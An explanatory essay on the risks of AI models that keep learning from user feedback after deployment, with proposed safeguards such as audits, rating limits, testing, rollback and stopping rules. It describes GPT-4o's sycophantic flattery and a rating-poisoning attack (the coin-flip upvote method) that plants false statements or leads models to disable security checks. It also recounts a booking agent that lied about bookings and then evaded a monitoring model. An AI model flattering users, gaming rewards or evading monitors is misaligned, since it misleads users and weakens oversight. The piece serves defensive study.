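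Cursor's claim is therefore most plausible for faults that users quickly notice and dislike, such as code that doesn't run. A security flaw may not cause trouble for months, long after the user has accepted the code.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

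OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small change in weighting can reverse which answer a model prefers. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

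The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI now commits to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good.

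This was a single update, and people decided to release it. In the three days between the full release and the start of the rollback, a loop that updated the model every five hours could have produced 14 more versions, each trained on reactions to the flawed version before it.

### Steering a shared model through ratings

The users who liked the sycophantic GPT-4o meant no harm, but a hostile user can damage a model deliberately. *FDI* (2024) had already shown that malicious feedback could corrupt systems that generate code, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what one user with no special access could do to a chatbot.

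The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one. The coin flip makes both answers about equally likely, which is when a rating changes the model most. If the company trains on these ratings, the model may repeat the false statement to users who never asked for a coin flip.

Hillel and colleagues tested this mainly on a model with 7 billion weights. When 200 of 2,000 ratings came from the attacker, the model chose a false description of an invented animal in 51% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Adding the target question to the attacker's prompts raised the rate to 65%.

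Ordinary ratings did little to dilute the attack. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile ratings all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. The number of hostile ratings therefore matters more here than their share of the data.

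The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. Even with 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers contained false statements. But after 200 hostile ratings, the model turned off a standard security check in 60% of its programs, perhaps because it could already write code that way. The effect also depended on the training method, and was only 11% on multiple-choice questions with DPO, a common alternative. Commercial services may have defences that the study could not test.

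### Other ways to learn from deployment

Several research systems from 2026 use different feedback or change something other than the whole model. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to read what follows each of an agent's actions, such as a user's reply or a test result. The judge rates the action as good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, the judge turns it into a hint, and the system trains the agent to respond as it would have with that hint.

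Agents learned simulated users' preferences in about 10.3 sessions. Learning this fast suits a personal agent, but in a shared model it could give one user considerable influence over the replies everyone else receives. Repeated votes from a judge offer little protection if the judge consistently misjudges a certain kind of reply.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) addresses services that get only written feedback and whose training servers cannot access users' systems. Its method extracts lessons from past interactions, trains the model on them and redeploys it to collect more.

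*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) updates a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to an otherwise fixed model. In the test, a model had to obey its operator's rules while an adaptive attacker tried to make it break them. The unadapted model complied 27.2% of the time. Compliance was 24.1% when the model was given past examples as context and 75.2% with the best method of updating the adapter. An automatic checker supplied the rewards, so the attacker could not falsify them.

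The experiments also support Cursor's concern about old data. With one training algorithm, reusing each interaction for up to 25 updates improved results, but raising the limit to 50 made training collapse.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, leave the agent's weights unchanged and store lessons as text. Their agent handled 97 simulated banking requests four times each. Its average success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct actions after a failure. Some of that gain must come from remembering the answers, because the requests were repeated.

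The agent saves lessons only after a task ends, and filters reject malicious or worthless ones. After a failure without a correction, it is allowed to record what to avoid but not to guess the right action. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system, tested it only with accurate feedback. A false lesson could spread widely, since every agent connected to the same memory can read it.

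### Auditing the rewards

These failures got past different safeguards, so an operator needs several. One is to regularly sample interactions at random and establish what happened using a source other than the reward. For a coding agent, an engineer could run and review the code, then compare the result with the reward the system assigned.

The audit sample must include interactions that the system dropped from training. The auditor would then catch broken tool calls, and also false claims about bookings if they check the booking records. The number of audits needed depends on the error rate, as with the trusted checks on the delivery robot's sensor. If the agent mistreats only 2% of users, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. The operator should therefore also sample separately from different groups of users and from unusually well-rated conversations.

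Engineers should use audit results to correct the reward rules, but not as another automatic reward. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking agent stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the second model often failed to detect. Auditors can also miss other harms, such as subtle security flaws.

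### Limiting the influence of each source

Because dilution offers little protection, the operator should limit how many ratings each account can contribute on a subject, as well as each account's share of the total. If an attack needs 100 ratings and each account can contribute five, the attacker needs 20 accounts. The operator can also exclude ratings of answers that the user dictated in the prompt, although an attacker may find a less obvious wording.

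These limits would stop the single attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study, but not a group of accounts that appear unrelated. They also would not have prevented the GPT-4o failure, because the bias in that case came from many ordinary users. Preventing it would have required a limit on the combined weight of all thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither kind of limit would prevent the broken tool calls, which came from Cursor's own data processing.

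### Testing every update

Each new version should pass a fixed set of tests before release. General ability tests catch forgetting and failed training runs, but they would not catch the attack through ratings, which left the model's general test scores almost unchanged. The tests should therefore also measure how often the agent does specific things, such as editing code, asking questions, sending invalid calls, disabling security checks or agreeing with a user's mistake.

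Each new version should be compared with a fixed older version as well as the latest one. Suppose the rules allow a new version to be 0.5% worse than its predecessor, and a release goes out every five hours, or 144 times a month. If each release used the full allowance, performance would fall by about half in a month, even though every version passed its comparison with the one before.

Tests can also give false reassurance. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into training, the model did better on standard safety tests but remained almost as harmful in the conversations about personal problems. People who try out each major version may notice problems that no test covers, as some of OpenAI's testers did, but they need the authority to delay a release. Harm that takes months to appear will still go undetected before release.

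### Keeping a version to restore

The operator should keep dated copies of the model from well before the latest release, because the previous version may already have the same fault. Staff should practise restoring these copies. While OpenAI was rolling back a model, it reduced the harm with a quicker change to the model's instructions.

If the bad feedback remains in storage after the weights are restored, the agent would learn from it again at the next update. With a system like CLaaS, the operator would have to remove the adapter and clear the stored interactions. Text lessons are easier to inspect and delete. But Tablan and colleagues' memory system also combines related lessons into new ones, so the operator would have to find everything derived from a false lesson.

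Keeping a restorable version limits the damage only from failures that somebody notices. Restoring it cannot remove insecure code that users have already added to their own programs.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

OpenAI had a warning from its testers but no rule that required it to wait. Before launch, an operator should write down which results require learning to stop, such as a 10% fall in the rate of edits, a rise in audited errors, a burst of ratings on one subject from new accounts, or rewards that rise while audited quality falls. When one of these occurs, the service should keep running on the last approved version while staff investigate.

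A rule based on editing rates would catch needless questions, even if users' ratings and surviving edits looked good. It would miss any behaviour that nobody thought to measure, such as the harmful encouragement of 2% of users.

Stopping rules can also respond to real changes in the environment. If a new release of a programming language makes the agent's usual edits fail, its results will fall even if the feedback is accurate. Freezing the agent would then prevent it from adapting when it most needs to. A stop should therefore trigger an immediate audit, and learning can resume once the audit shows that the rewards are accurate.
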